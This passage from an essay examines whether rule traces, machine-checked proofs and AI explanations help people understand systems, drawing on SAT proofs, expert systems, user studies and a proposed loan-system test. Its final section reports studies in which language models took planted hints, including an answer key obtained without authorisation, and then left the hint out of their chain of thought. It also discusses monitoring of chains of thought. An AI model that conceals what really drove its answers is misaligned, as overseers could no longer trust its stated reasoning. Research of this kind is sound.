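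The positive half is easy to check, since a computer can confirm a valid division in a second. For the negative half, they gave a satisfiability solver two conditions for each triple: at least one of its numbers is in the first group, and at least one is in the second. After removing triples that could not affect the answer, they had 14,672 conditions on 3,745 numbers. They split the problem into a million cases, split each of those again, and ran the solver on 800 processor cores for about two days. The solver found a contradiction in every case.

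The solver's proof log takes up almost 200 terabytes. A person reading a thousand characters a minute, day and night, would need about 380,000 years to finish it. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate the log in about 13,000 hours of processor time, and checking it takes another 16,000. A person has to read only the 19-line program that generated the conditions.

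So there is very good evidence that the theorem is true. But Heule and colleagues say that, from a human point of view, such proofs are "a giant heap of random information". Following a thousand of the million cases would not help a reader understand why the remaining cases fail.

### Rules that affect one another

Both examples are large because of the search. A system can also be hard to understand because it has many rules, even if each decision uses only a few of them.

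XCON, a program that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure customers' computer orders, had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that it grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. A trace from January might therefore cite rules that DEC had rewritten by December. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming so hard to change that DEC designed a new rule language, RIME, for its successor. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) calls the maintenance problem a "nightmare" and attributes much of it to rules whose functions nobody had specified well, which made them hard to understand and modify.

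A maintainer could see from the trace of one order which rules XCON had used. But to change a rule safely, the maintainer also had to know which other orders depended on it and which other rules the change would affect. With 6,200 rules, about 19 million pairs might affect each other.

The loan system is a small example of this. Suppose the lender also has a fraud-detection rule: if income is stable, do not request bank statements. Someone then adds a rule that an applicant with a guarantor counts as having a stable income, to approve more young people. As a result, the lender also stops requesting bank statements from everyone with a guarantor. Neither rule refers to the other, and traces from before the change could not have revealed the problem.

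Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, explain why rule bases are prone to this. Rules read and write a shared store of facts rather than calling one another directly, and any rule may react to what another has written. This makes rules easy to add or remove, but anyone predicting the next step has to keep the entire store in mind and rescan all the rules after every step.

One example is a set of five rules for adding two single digits. To add 4 and 2, the rules start a counter at 0 and a running total at 2, then raise both by one until the counter reaches 4. A conventional program does this in five short lines that are easy to follow. The rules are harder to follow because they have no fixed sequence. One rule sets the total to its starting value only if no total exists yet, because the system has no other way to detect that this step is already done. Another rule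 writes new rules, such as "the number after 3 is 4". When the calculation ends, the system has twelve rules, and one of the new ones gives the sum of 4 and 2 directly. The trace of this calculation therefore does not predict the trace of the same calculation next time. The order of the rules also matters, because the system would not add at all if the rule that writes new rules came first.

### What no general procedure can decide

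Davis and King note that a rule system of this general kind can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Some questions about such systems therefore have no general method of solution.

Suppose there were a predictor, a program that takes any rule base and any input and always correctly determines whether the engine will eventually stop. Since rules can express any program, they can express the predictor. One could then write a rule base $R$ that takes any rule base as input and uses the predictor to determine whether that rule base would stop when given itself as input. If the prediction is "stops", $R$ loops forever. If the prediction is "never stops", $R$ stops. Now give $R$ itself as input. Whatever the prediction, $R$ does the opposite, so the predictor is wrong, and no such predictor can exist.

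Henry Rice extended this result in 1953 to every question about what a program computes, except those with the same answer for all programs. His theorem covers, for example, the question of whether a rule base ever approves an applicant with no income. No single method can answer that question for every rule base, but someone may still be able to answer it for a particular one, and for a small rule base the answer may be obvious.

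### What restricted languages give back

The lender's four rules are too simple for this argument to apply. They contain no loops and use only three yes-or-no tests, on employment, pension and debt ratio. That gives $2^3 = 8$ kinds of applicant, so anyone can list every decision the rules can produce.

The number of kinds of applicant doubles with each extra test, so with 40 tests there are about a trillion. Listing them all is impractical, but a solver can still search for an applicant who is approved without an income. If none exists, the solver can produce a proof log that shows this.

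Datalog, a restricted relative of Prolog, is one option between the lender's rules and a full programming language. It cannot construct new objects, so its engine can draw only finitely many conclusions from a given file and always stops. Even so, if the rules can feed back into their own conditions, no general procedure can determine whether two Datalog programs always give the same answers.

A fixed format also lets a program inspect the rules. Davis and King give the example of two rules with the same conditions but opposite conclusions, which a program can find without knowing anything about the subject. It can also find a rule made redundant by another that reaches the same conclusion from fewer conditions.

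Yen and colleagues built a language in which each rule can only request a named operation, such as "display the car's status", and separate methods describe how to carry it out. The developer states for each operation how the system should choose among the methods. For example, the system can run every method that applies, so that the driver sees the warnings about both tyre pressure and brake fluid. In ordinary rule systems, this choice often depends on general tie-breaking conventions that readers cannot see in the rules.

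Davis and King point out that these restrictions on format can make some knowledge awkward to express, so that a simple loop takes several rules where a conventional program would need a line or two. If a developer gets round the format by adding marker facts that exist only to trigger one particular rule, the program loses most of the clarity the format was supposed to provide.

### Proofs that explain and proofs that only establish

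Mathematicians had debated the difference between checking and understanding long before computers wrote proofs. The formula for adding the whole numbers up to $n$ is a standard illustration:

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

One proof uses induction. The formula is right for $n = 1$, and if it is right for some $n$, a line of algebra shows that it is right for $n + 1$. This establishes the formula, but you have to know it already, and the proof gives little idea of where it came from. In the other proof, you write the sum twice, with the second copy reversed under the first. The first column is $1 + n$, the next is $2 + (n-1)$, and every column adds up to $n + 1$. There are $n$ columns, so twice the sum is $n(n+1)$.

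The philosopher Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that a proof explains a theorem if it depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, so that one can vary that thing and see how the theorem changes. The pairing proof meets this test because it depends on the numbers being evenly spaced, so it also works for 5, 8, 11 and 14, where both pairs add up to 19. Steiner's test resembles Woodward's, in which one changes a cause to see whether the effect changes. Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected in 1987 that whether a proof explains anything depends on what the reader is asking. Even so, it is hard to think of a "why" question that a reader could answer from the 200-terabyte log, apart from why we should believe the theorem.

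The mathematician William Thurston argued in a 1994 essay that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a long computer calculation, but many mathematicians were dissatisfied with the proof. Thurston thought most of them accepted the result but wanted to understand why it was true.

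### The Riemann hypothesis

This situation stopped being unusual in 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, if $\zeta(s) = 0$, then the real part of $s$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}$. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean rather than as a conventional paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) says this is probably more than people had ever written in that language.

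This proof is machine-checked. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it the next day on four grounds:

- The statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, is right. Experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people had repeated this.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent programs had compared them.
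- Every step is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

These checks cover several of the problems with traces described earlier, such as a symbol with the wrong meaning or a bug in the engine, without requiring anyone to understand the argument. The only mathematics a person had to read was the statement, which fits on a few lines.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. If first principles are the rules the system was given, a trace to them could hardly be more literal. Yet *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

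The proof's size makes it look somewhat harder to understand than it is. According to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), Alpöge first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and the real figure was about 60,000. He had made the Lean version long on purpose and expected most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. Within days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, had rewritten it in about 300,000 lines, making it about 58 times shorter, and added a reading guide. At 50 lines a page, the shorter version would still fill 6,000 pages.

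De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from, and that the AI proofs fail this test. By that definition, the log for the Pythagorean triples is not a proof either. The definition does not make the hypothesis less certain, but it identifies what was missing on the day of the release, which was human understanding of the proofs.

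Mathematicians had learned more from one of the 377 AI-produced results that OpenAI announced in October, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under this weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the zeros of the zeta function stay a fixed distance away from the line where the real part of $s$ is 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how number theorists worked through the argument. Many had expected that any proof would need new concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Number theorists learned that tools they already had were connected in ways they had not noticed.

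But a readable proof can still be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page proof written without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people, using AI coding agents, translated Masullo's proof into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The argument also rested on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

### Requiring authors to explain

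AI-generated papers have made it harder to assume that authors understand what they submit. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that AI is, more and more often, doing almost all the work behind results comparable to papers at major theory conferences. The organisers of STOC 2027, one of those conferences, write in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce a paper on an important problem without understanding it. They allow authors to use AI but require a video in which an author explains the work.

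A video is good evidence that the author has some understanding of the result. But an author can give a clear and convincing talk about an argument that differs from the one in the paper, so the video is weaker evidence about the proof, which still has to be checked separately.

### Understanding in layers

A defender of large traces can reply that nobody understands a long proof all at once. Mathematicians divide it into lemmas, smaller results that the main argument uses. A reader who accepts a lemma can skip its proof and still follow the arguments that use it. If the main argument needs only four lemmas, a person can fully understand how it follows from them, leave their proofs to a checker, and read the proof of any lemma that looks doubtful.

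For this to work, the conclusion has to follow from the summary. The line of best play that a chess program prints fails this test, because the chosen move might be a mistake even if every move in the line is as stated. The loan rules have a summary that passes: the lender approves people whose debt ratio is below 0.40 and who have either 12 months in a job or a pension. A solver can confirm that this agrees with the four rules for all eight kinds of applicant. If the summary were "the lender requires 12 months in a job", the solver would find a pensioner without 12 months in a job whom the lender approves.

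Heule and colleagues found a top layer of this sort for the Pythagorean triples. In every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. But

$$5180^2 + 5865^2 = 7825^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 625^2 + 7800^2 = 7825^2$$

so 7,825 would complete a triple in whichever group it joined. This is short and satisfying, and it moves the question to why those four numbers have to be where they are. The answer to that again comes from a computer search. It was also a separate calculation, so the 200-terabyte log does not establish the two facts on which this summary depends.

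Readers need similar care with the written accounts of the Riemann proof, several of which McBurnett lists. Michael Rubinstein published a 265-page exposition, which AI models wrote under his direction, and later a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Lean checked the code but not this prose, so the prose may contain errors even though the theorem is right. Two other projects make such errors easier to find. Jimmie Adriazola's 73-page account, also drafted with AI, states exactly which steps it takes on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki's interactive atlas links the parts of the argument to the corresponding lines of Lean. McBurnett also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who considers AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed" because it tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones.

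In a rule base, modules can serve as lemmas. If the lender's fraud rules had been able to read only a fixed list of facts that excluded "stable income", the new rule about guarantors could not have affected them, and a summary of the fraud module would have stayed true after the change. But the language has to enforce the list, because if the limit exists only in the documentation, someone can write a rule that ignores it.

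Some results may have no layers of explanation that would help a reader understand them. Heule and colleagues leave open whether their theorem has a proof that a person could read, or whether the best possible proof splits it into an enormous number of cases.

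## Testing whether traces help people understand a system

A trace can be faithful, complete and short and still leave its reader unable to predict what the system will do next. Builders of expert systems noticed this early. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues write in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* that experience with programs such as MYCIN showed that paraphrasing a program's chain of reasoning does not make it easy to understand. Researchers have since run experiments with readers, and the results depend heavily on the task.

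### What to ask the reader

The most direct method resembles a school reading test, in which children read a passage and answer questions about it. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, define the comprehensibility of a logic program as the average accuracy with which people can use it to classify new cases, after studying it briefly and without seeing it again. For the loan system, one could show someone the four rules for two minutes, take them away, and ask what the program would decide about an applicant with 20 months in the job, no pension and a debt ratio of 0.45. (It would refuse the loan.)

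People can also learn a system's habits from its decisions alone, so the test needs a comparison group. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measure the effect of an explanation as a difference in accuracy on new cases:

$$\text{effect} = C_{\text{with explanation}} - C_{\text{examples only}}$$

They call the explanation beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative.

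Predicting a decision is usually easier than working out what would change it. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested 340 people on a small neural network that classified wines or mushrooms, using a decision tree, a set of weights or a mixture of the two to explain it. Participants were less accurate at changing one attribute to get a different classification than at predicting the classification. The tree was also harder to use from memory than on the screen, but the weights were not. Because the tree only approximated the network, someone who followed it perfectly would still sometimes have predicted wrongly. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes a similar pattern in an earlier study of rule sets, where readers predicted decisions quickly and accurately but did worse on what-if questions.

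Loan applicants who were refused and want to know what to change are asking a what-if question. A lender that ran only a prediction test could therefore overestimate how much its traces help these applicants.

Researchers can also test whether readers notice mistakes. The loan program might break its own rules, for example by refusing someone with exactly 12 months in the job. Or it might follow its rules and still make a bad decision, such as approving an applicant whose job ends next Friday. A reader can catch a broken rule by checking the trace against the rule base, but has to look at facts the trace leaves out to discover that the job is ending.

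### Acceptance and satisfaction

Many studies measure whether people like or accept an explanation rather than whether it helps them understand the system. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system that offered traces, justifications and accounts of its strategy. The explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most. This is some evidence that professionals want the reasons behind the rules, which a plain trace doesn't include.

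The experiment used a small sample of twenty people and did not test whether the auditors could predict the system's next conclusion or spot a bad one. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply in other fields where decisions are hard to verify. In those fields, an explanation that makes people more willing to accept advice is useful only if the advice is usually right.

The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations based on rules or examples often increased people's reliance on an AI's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, lists an experiment in which people trusted rule-based explanations more than example-based ones when making decisions, but trusted example-based ones more in a proxy task where they only had to guess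 the AI's answer.

An explanation can improve people's decisions even if they find it harder to understand. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some had no AI advice, some had only a recommendation, and others had a recommendation with one of four styles of explanation. Participants found counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would reverse the recommendation, less understandable than other styles, but these explanations improved the overall accuracy of their decisions. The study used a learned model and measured the quality of loan decisions rather than knowledge of the model, but its results are a reason not to choose an explanation by asking people which one they find clearest.

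### Applying rules that a program had learned

The best evidence for explicit rules comes from an experiment that Muggleton and colleagues ran with 43 cognitive science students. The students had to work out when two substances in an invented chemistry counted as "exothermic". Two substances qualified if a third linked them in the way a parent links a grandparent to a grandchild. A program called Metagol had learned the rules for this concept from examples.

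One group of 22 students first saw only the examples. Thirteen of them tried to write down the rule, and one succeeded. Excluding that student, the group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new pairs. After seeing Metagol's rules, the same students averaged 5.24. A second group of 21 students saw the rules without trying to find them first and averaged 4.33, so practice with the questions probably doesn't account for most of the improvement.

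All the students had a good background in Prolog and logic, though, and loan applicants might do much worse. The students also read general rules, whereas a trace shows how rules apply to one case, so its reader has to work out the general rule or find the rule base.

In another experiment, with 78 students, Muggleton and colleagues varied the names in four small programs about family relations. Some students saw rules that used "father" and "mother", and others saw the same rules with "q1" and "q2". The familiar names made the programs easier to understand, because students could draw on what they already knew about families. In a lender's system, the name "stable income" is likely to have a similar effect. It will help people predict decisions about typical employees and pensioners, but mislead them about a civil servant who started a permanent job last month.

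The same experiment shows that a program's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. Students averaged about 6.2 out of 7 on the great-grandparent program, which had up to eight rules, but about 4.2 on the ancestor program, which had at most four. The ancestor rules refer to themselves: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of someone who is an ancestor of Y. A reader has to apply them repeatedly and keep track of the unfinished steps. Every student did the ancestor program last, so tiredness may also have lowered its scores.

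### An explanation that made players worse

Ai and colleagues tested whether learned rules could also do harm. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already played well, so the researchers disguised the game as the Island Game. Players take turns to claim territories and win by holding all three on an island or three with the same resource.

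The study recruited 90 people online and analysed results from 58 whose scores on the first test were neither very high nor very low. Everyone chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the original 15. During training, half of the 58 saw only which moves were correct. The other half also saw text and pictures generated from rules that a program had learned.

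The effect depended on how far ahead the player had to look:

| Position | The learned rule, roughly | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make the winning move | None |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs while the opponent has none | Better play (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, so that after the opponent's reply you can reach a two-move win | Worse play (p = 0.005) |

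A player has a pair when they hold two territories and would win the game by taking a third, free one. Counting pairs is a useful shortcut for finding a two-move win, because the opponent can block only one pair. For a one-move win, applying the rule is no easier than looking for the winning move. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), which builds on this work, states the general condition that an explanation has no benefit unless applying it takes less mental effort than a solution that needs less background knowledge.

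To explain the harm, Ai and colleagues suggest that the rule for three-move wins was too large to learn. They treat learning as a search through possible rules. If there are $m$ templates for a clause, each with at most $j$ conditions, and $p$ basic concepts to fill them with, the number of possible programs with $n$ clauses is

$$m^n p^{(1+j)n}$$

In the Island Game, $m = 4$, $j = 2$ and $p = 2$, so this equals $32^n$. Two clauses give 1,024 possibilities, and four give about a million. The rule for three-move wins has seven clauses when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion. When participants described their strategies, the online players rarely managed more than two clauses' worth, and a group of students rarely more than four. A player who remembers half of a seven-clause rule may do worse than one who never saw it.

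This account is plausible, but the evidence for the limit comes from the same experiment whose results the limit is supposed to explain. The harm has also been shown in only one game. In the student group, the main comparison had seven people with explanations and two without, too few to confirm anything.

People can use a rule without being able to state it. For two-move wins, only 3 of the online players' 70 written descriptions met the standard for high quality, although the explanations had improved their play. The researchers mostly asked about wrong or hesitant moves, so the descriptions may understate what players knew. Still, asking readers only to explain the system in their own words could miss real learning.

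### Length, new concepts and grouping

Even a short argument made of simple statements can be hard to follow. Matthew Horridge and colleagues studied this in 2011 with ontologies, which are sets of logical statements, or axioms, that define the terms of a subject. They gave people who knew the ontology language small sets of axioms and asked whether a conclusion followed. One of the group's examples, slightly simplified, has four axioms:

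- No person is a film.
- Everything rated R is a film.
- Anything whose violence levels are all high is rated R.
- Only films have violence levels.

Anything with a violence level is a film, by the last axiom. Anything without one trivially meets the condition that all its violence levels are high, so it counts as rated R and is also a film. Everything is therefore a film, and since no person is a film, it follows that there are no people. Each axiom takes a few seconds to read, but few readers would think of the case with no violence level. Participants' errors broadly supported a measure of difficulty that took account of such features as well as size. A weakness of yes-or-no questions is that someone can answer correctly without seeing why the conclusion follows.

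*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 1,000 people answered prediction and what-if questions about models that researchers usually consider interpretable. Their accuracy fell as the number of operations needed to run the model rose.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested several sources of difficulty separately. They wrote rules about which meals or medicines suit imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or said whether changing a fact would change the answer. The table gives the estimated extra time per question.

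| Change to the rules or the question | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line of rules | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| A what-if question instead of a prediction (in the test of length) | 13.7 seconds | 21 seconds |

An intermediate concept is a combination of facts that the rules use more than once. For example, the lender's rules might repeatedly use "12 months in the job or a pension". Participants took 8 seconds longer for meals and 13 seconds longer for medicines when the combination had a name and its own line than when it was written out wherever it was needed. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that the extra definitions made the rules harder to scan.

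Given this result, applicants might find "12 months in the job or a pension, and a debt ratio below 0.40" quicker to use than rules that go through "stable income". A name for the concept would probably help more in a large rule base that used it in fifty places. Muggleton and colleagues found only weak evidence of such a benefit. An extra named concept raised scores for the long great-grandparent program when the other names were meaningless, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

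None of the changes to the rules had a clear effect on accuracy in the alien experiments. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules mostly slowed people down. They also analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because the rest had failed practice questions. The results therefore describe people who can already follow such rules, which some loan applicants cannot do.

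The study closest to a real trace is *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, by Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026). They used xclingo, the tool that builds derivation trees for answer set programs, to explain why a flower has a scent, a mushroom is tolerant or a cactus grows slowly. Participants saw two explained examples of each and then classified six new ones without explanations. There were four versions of the explanations:

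- The full trace listed every fact the rules had used.
- A grouped version merged facts that lead to the same result, so that "water" and "mud" became "water or mud".
- A shortened version removed facts shared by every case in the experiment, such as spiky leaves.
- A combined version did both.

People who saw grouped facts classified new cases more accurately than people who saw full traces, whether or not the explanation was also shortened. Removing facts without grouping them had no significant effect on accuracy. People whose explanations were both grouped and shortened answered faster than those who saw full traces or grouping alone, so removing facts seems to save time once they are grouped. People who saw shortened but ungrouped explanations were not significantly faster than those who saw full traces, but there were only 15 of them. Confidence did not differ significantly between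 the groups, so it would have been a poor guide to which explanations worked.

The overall effect on accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the groups ranged from 15 to 44 people. (They add up to 97, although the paper gives a total of 99.) Every group received some explanation, so the experiment can't show that a full trace is better than none. Participants had studied only cases that belonged to a category, and they judged such cases more accurately (82% correct) than cases that did not belong (70%). People shown only a lender's traces of approved loans might likewise do worse on refusals.

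The shortened explanations, like sufficient reasons that rely on constraints, are safe only for the cases the researchers considered. Someone who reads one could misclassify a flower without spiky leaves.

### Seeing the formula and missing its mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who understand a model are better at catching its errors. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a formula that added up weighted facts about each apartment, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. Most of the experiments also compared a formula that used two facts with one that used eight.

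In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula predicted its output best. They did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have improved their estimates. The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula greatly overpriced. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not.

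The second experiment produced the same result with prices closer to the US average. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The difference returned in the fourth experiment, except among people who saw a message saying the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the details of the formula distracted people from what was unusual about the apartment.

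The model was a weighted sum rather than a set of rules, and a rule trace may affect attention differently. The participants were not estate agents, and the evidence about mistakes comes from a few unusual apartments. But the same people were best at predicting the model's output and worse at correcting its mistakes, so a lender can't use a prediction test to show that its staff will catch bad decisions. To help staff catch them, a lender could easily try having loan officers record an opinion before seeing the trace and having the program flag unusual applications.

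### A test for the loan system

A lender could run a small experiment of its own. It would randomly divide participants into three groups and give them all the same 12 past applications, six approved and six refused, for the same length of time:

- The control group sees the facts of each case and the decision.
- The trace group also sees the full trace.
- The short-reason group sees one sentence instead of the trace, such as "refused because you have less than 12 months in the job and no pension".

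The lender then takes this material away and asks participants to predict 12 new decisions. It has to choose these cases carefully. Of the eight kinds of applicant that the rules distinguish, someone who thinks only the debt ratio matters would predict seven correctly. The following set is harder to pass by luck:

| Applicants | Number | Decision | What a reader who gets them wrong may believe |
|---|---|---|---|
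| Under 12 months, no pension, ratio below 0.40 | 3 | refuse | Only the debt ratio matters |
| 12 months or a pension, ratio of 0.40 or more | 3 | refuse | The debt ratio doesn't matter |
| Under 12 months, a pension, ratio below 0.40 | 3 | approve | Pensions don't matter |
| At least 12 months, no pension, ratio below 0.40 | 3 | approve | Only pensions make income stable |

A person who answers "refuse" every time scores 6, and a person who follows any one of the four mistaken beliefs scores 9. An average well above 9 would suggest that most people had learned the whole policy.

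Participants then answer a few what-if questions, such as which single change would get a refused applicant a loan. In the last task, they review another 12 decisions and mark any that look wrong. The trace group sees the traces during this task, because staff would have them at work. Two decisions break the lender's rules. Two others follow the rules but conflict with a document in the file, such as a contract that ends next Friday or one that shows 14 months of employment where the clerk typed 9. The lender should count false alarms as well as mistakes found, since someone who marks every decision as wrong will find all four. Participants rate clarity and trust at the end, and the lender reports those ratings separately.

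If prediction scores have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, 45 people per group would give the lender roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-point difference between two groups. The lender should test applicants and loan officers separately, since Muggleton's students and the Island Game players show how much background can matter.

The lender should decide before the experiment which results would count against the trace. The clearest such result would be that the trace group predicts no better than the control group, provided the experiment was large enough to rule out a useful benefit. If both groups score 11 or 12, participants learned the policy from the decisions alone, and the test can't show whether the traces add anything. If the short-reason group does as well as the trace group on every task, applicants don't need the full trace, although an auditor still might.

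It would be worse if the trace group missed more of the four bad decisions than the control group. If the trace group also rated their trust in the system highest, the trace would be making people more comfortable with the system but less able to correct it.

A good result for four rules would not carry over to a rule base of thousands of rules, like XCON's. Twelve traces could show a reader only a small part of such a system. The lender would have to include new applications that depend on rules none of those traces used, and let participants answer that they cannot tell.

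## Comparing symbolic traces with explanations of neural networks

Even if the lender's experiment shows that traces help people, it won't show that the lender needs a symbolic system, since an explanation of a neural network might help them just as much. A fair comparison has to give both systems the same task, because four loan rules are easy to explain whatever program applies them. Both systems also have to do the task about equally well, or the lender is choosing between a better explanation and better performance. Finally, the auditor should test both explanations the same way. An auditor who deletes the postcode to check a symbolic trace should also delete it to check the network's explanation, without assuming the result in either case.

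### What-if answers and importance scores

Some explanations are as easy to get from a network as from rules. To find out whether three more months in the job would have helped the refused applicant, the lender changes 9 months to 12 and runs the network again. The answer is exact, and the Court of Justice of the European Union said this sort of information could be enough for an applicant. Rules are better for more general questions. Rule 1 covers everyone with 12 months or more, while a trained network might approve at 12 months and refuse at 15, so the lender has to check each value.

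Importance scores are meant to summarise many such runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the two best-known methods. LIME makes small changes to one applicant's file, records the network's outputs, and fits a weighted sum that roughly matches them near that applicant. SHAP tests combinations of inputs and uses a formula from game theory to divide the output among the inputs. Both often treat inputs as independent when they aren't. If people in new jobs tend to have more debt, varying job length and debt separately creates combinations that few real applicants have.

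The scores also depend heavily on the model. Two classifiers with comparable accuracy can give substantially different rankings for the same data. Both rankings could be right if the classifiers work differently, but then the lender can learn little about credit risk itself from either.

A solver could find an exact sufficient reason for a decision by the loan network, which has just 21 numbers, but exact methods can't yet handle networks anywhere near the size of a language model.

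### Planted hints

Many language models now also write out reasoning in ordinary English before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. It looks like a trace, and most people can read it without training. But the model generates it in the same way as any other text, so somebody has to test whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

Chen and colleagues tested the faithfulness of chains of thought in 2025 by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation was no more likely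 to be faithful.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of switches, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation, and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

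The definition matters a lot. Young used two classifiers. The first accepted any matching phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The second was a single language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by matching phrases and panel | Acknowledged, by dependence on the hint |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 68.6% | 35.5% |
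| "A Stanford professor believes this answer" | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An answer key hidden in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| "The automated grader expects this answer" | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

In the cases that included a professor's opinion, the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor but appeared to rely on the opinion only about half the time. In the other half, a reader would see the decisive fact without learning that it was decisive. Decision tree traces have the opposite fault of including facts that made no difference.

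People who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked for exactly one answer option, so the final answer may have been too short to include reasons. A model that is unsure can also switch answers by chance, in which case leaving out the hint is accurate.

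The lender could run this test by adding a note to some files saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. No rule in the lender's symbolic system uses such notes, so they can't affect the decision. This advantage comes from the system's narrow input rather than from printing the steps, so a network that receives only three numbers has it too.

An incomplete chain of thought can still help to detect misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. A monitor needs only a clue that something is wrong, which is not enough for an applicant who needs to know why they were refused.

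### Hard problems without visible reasoning

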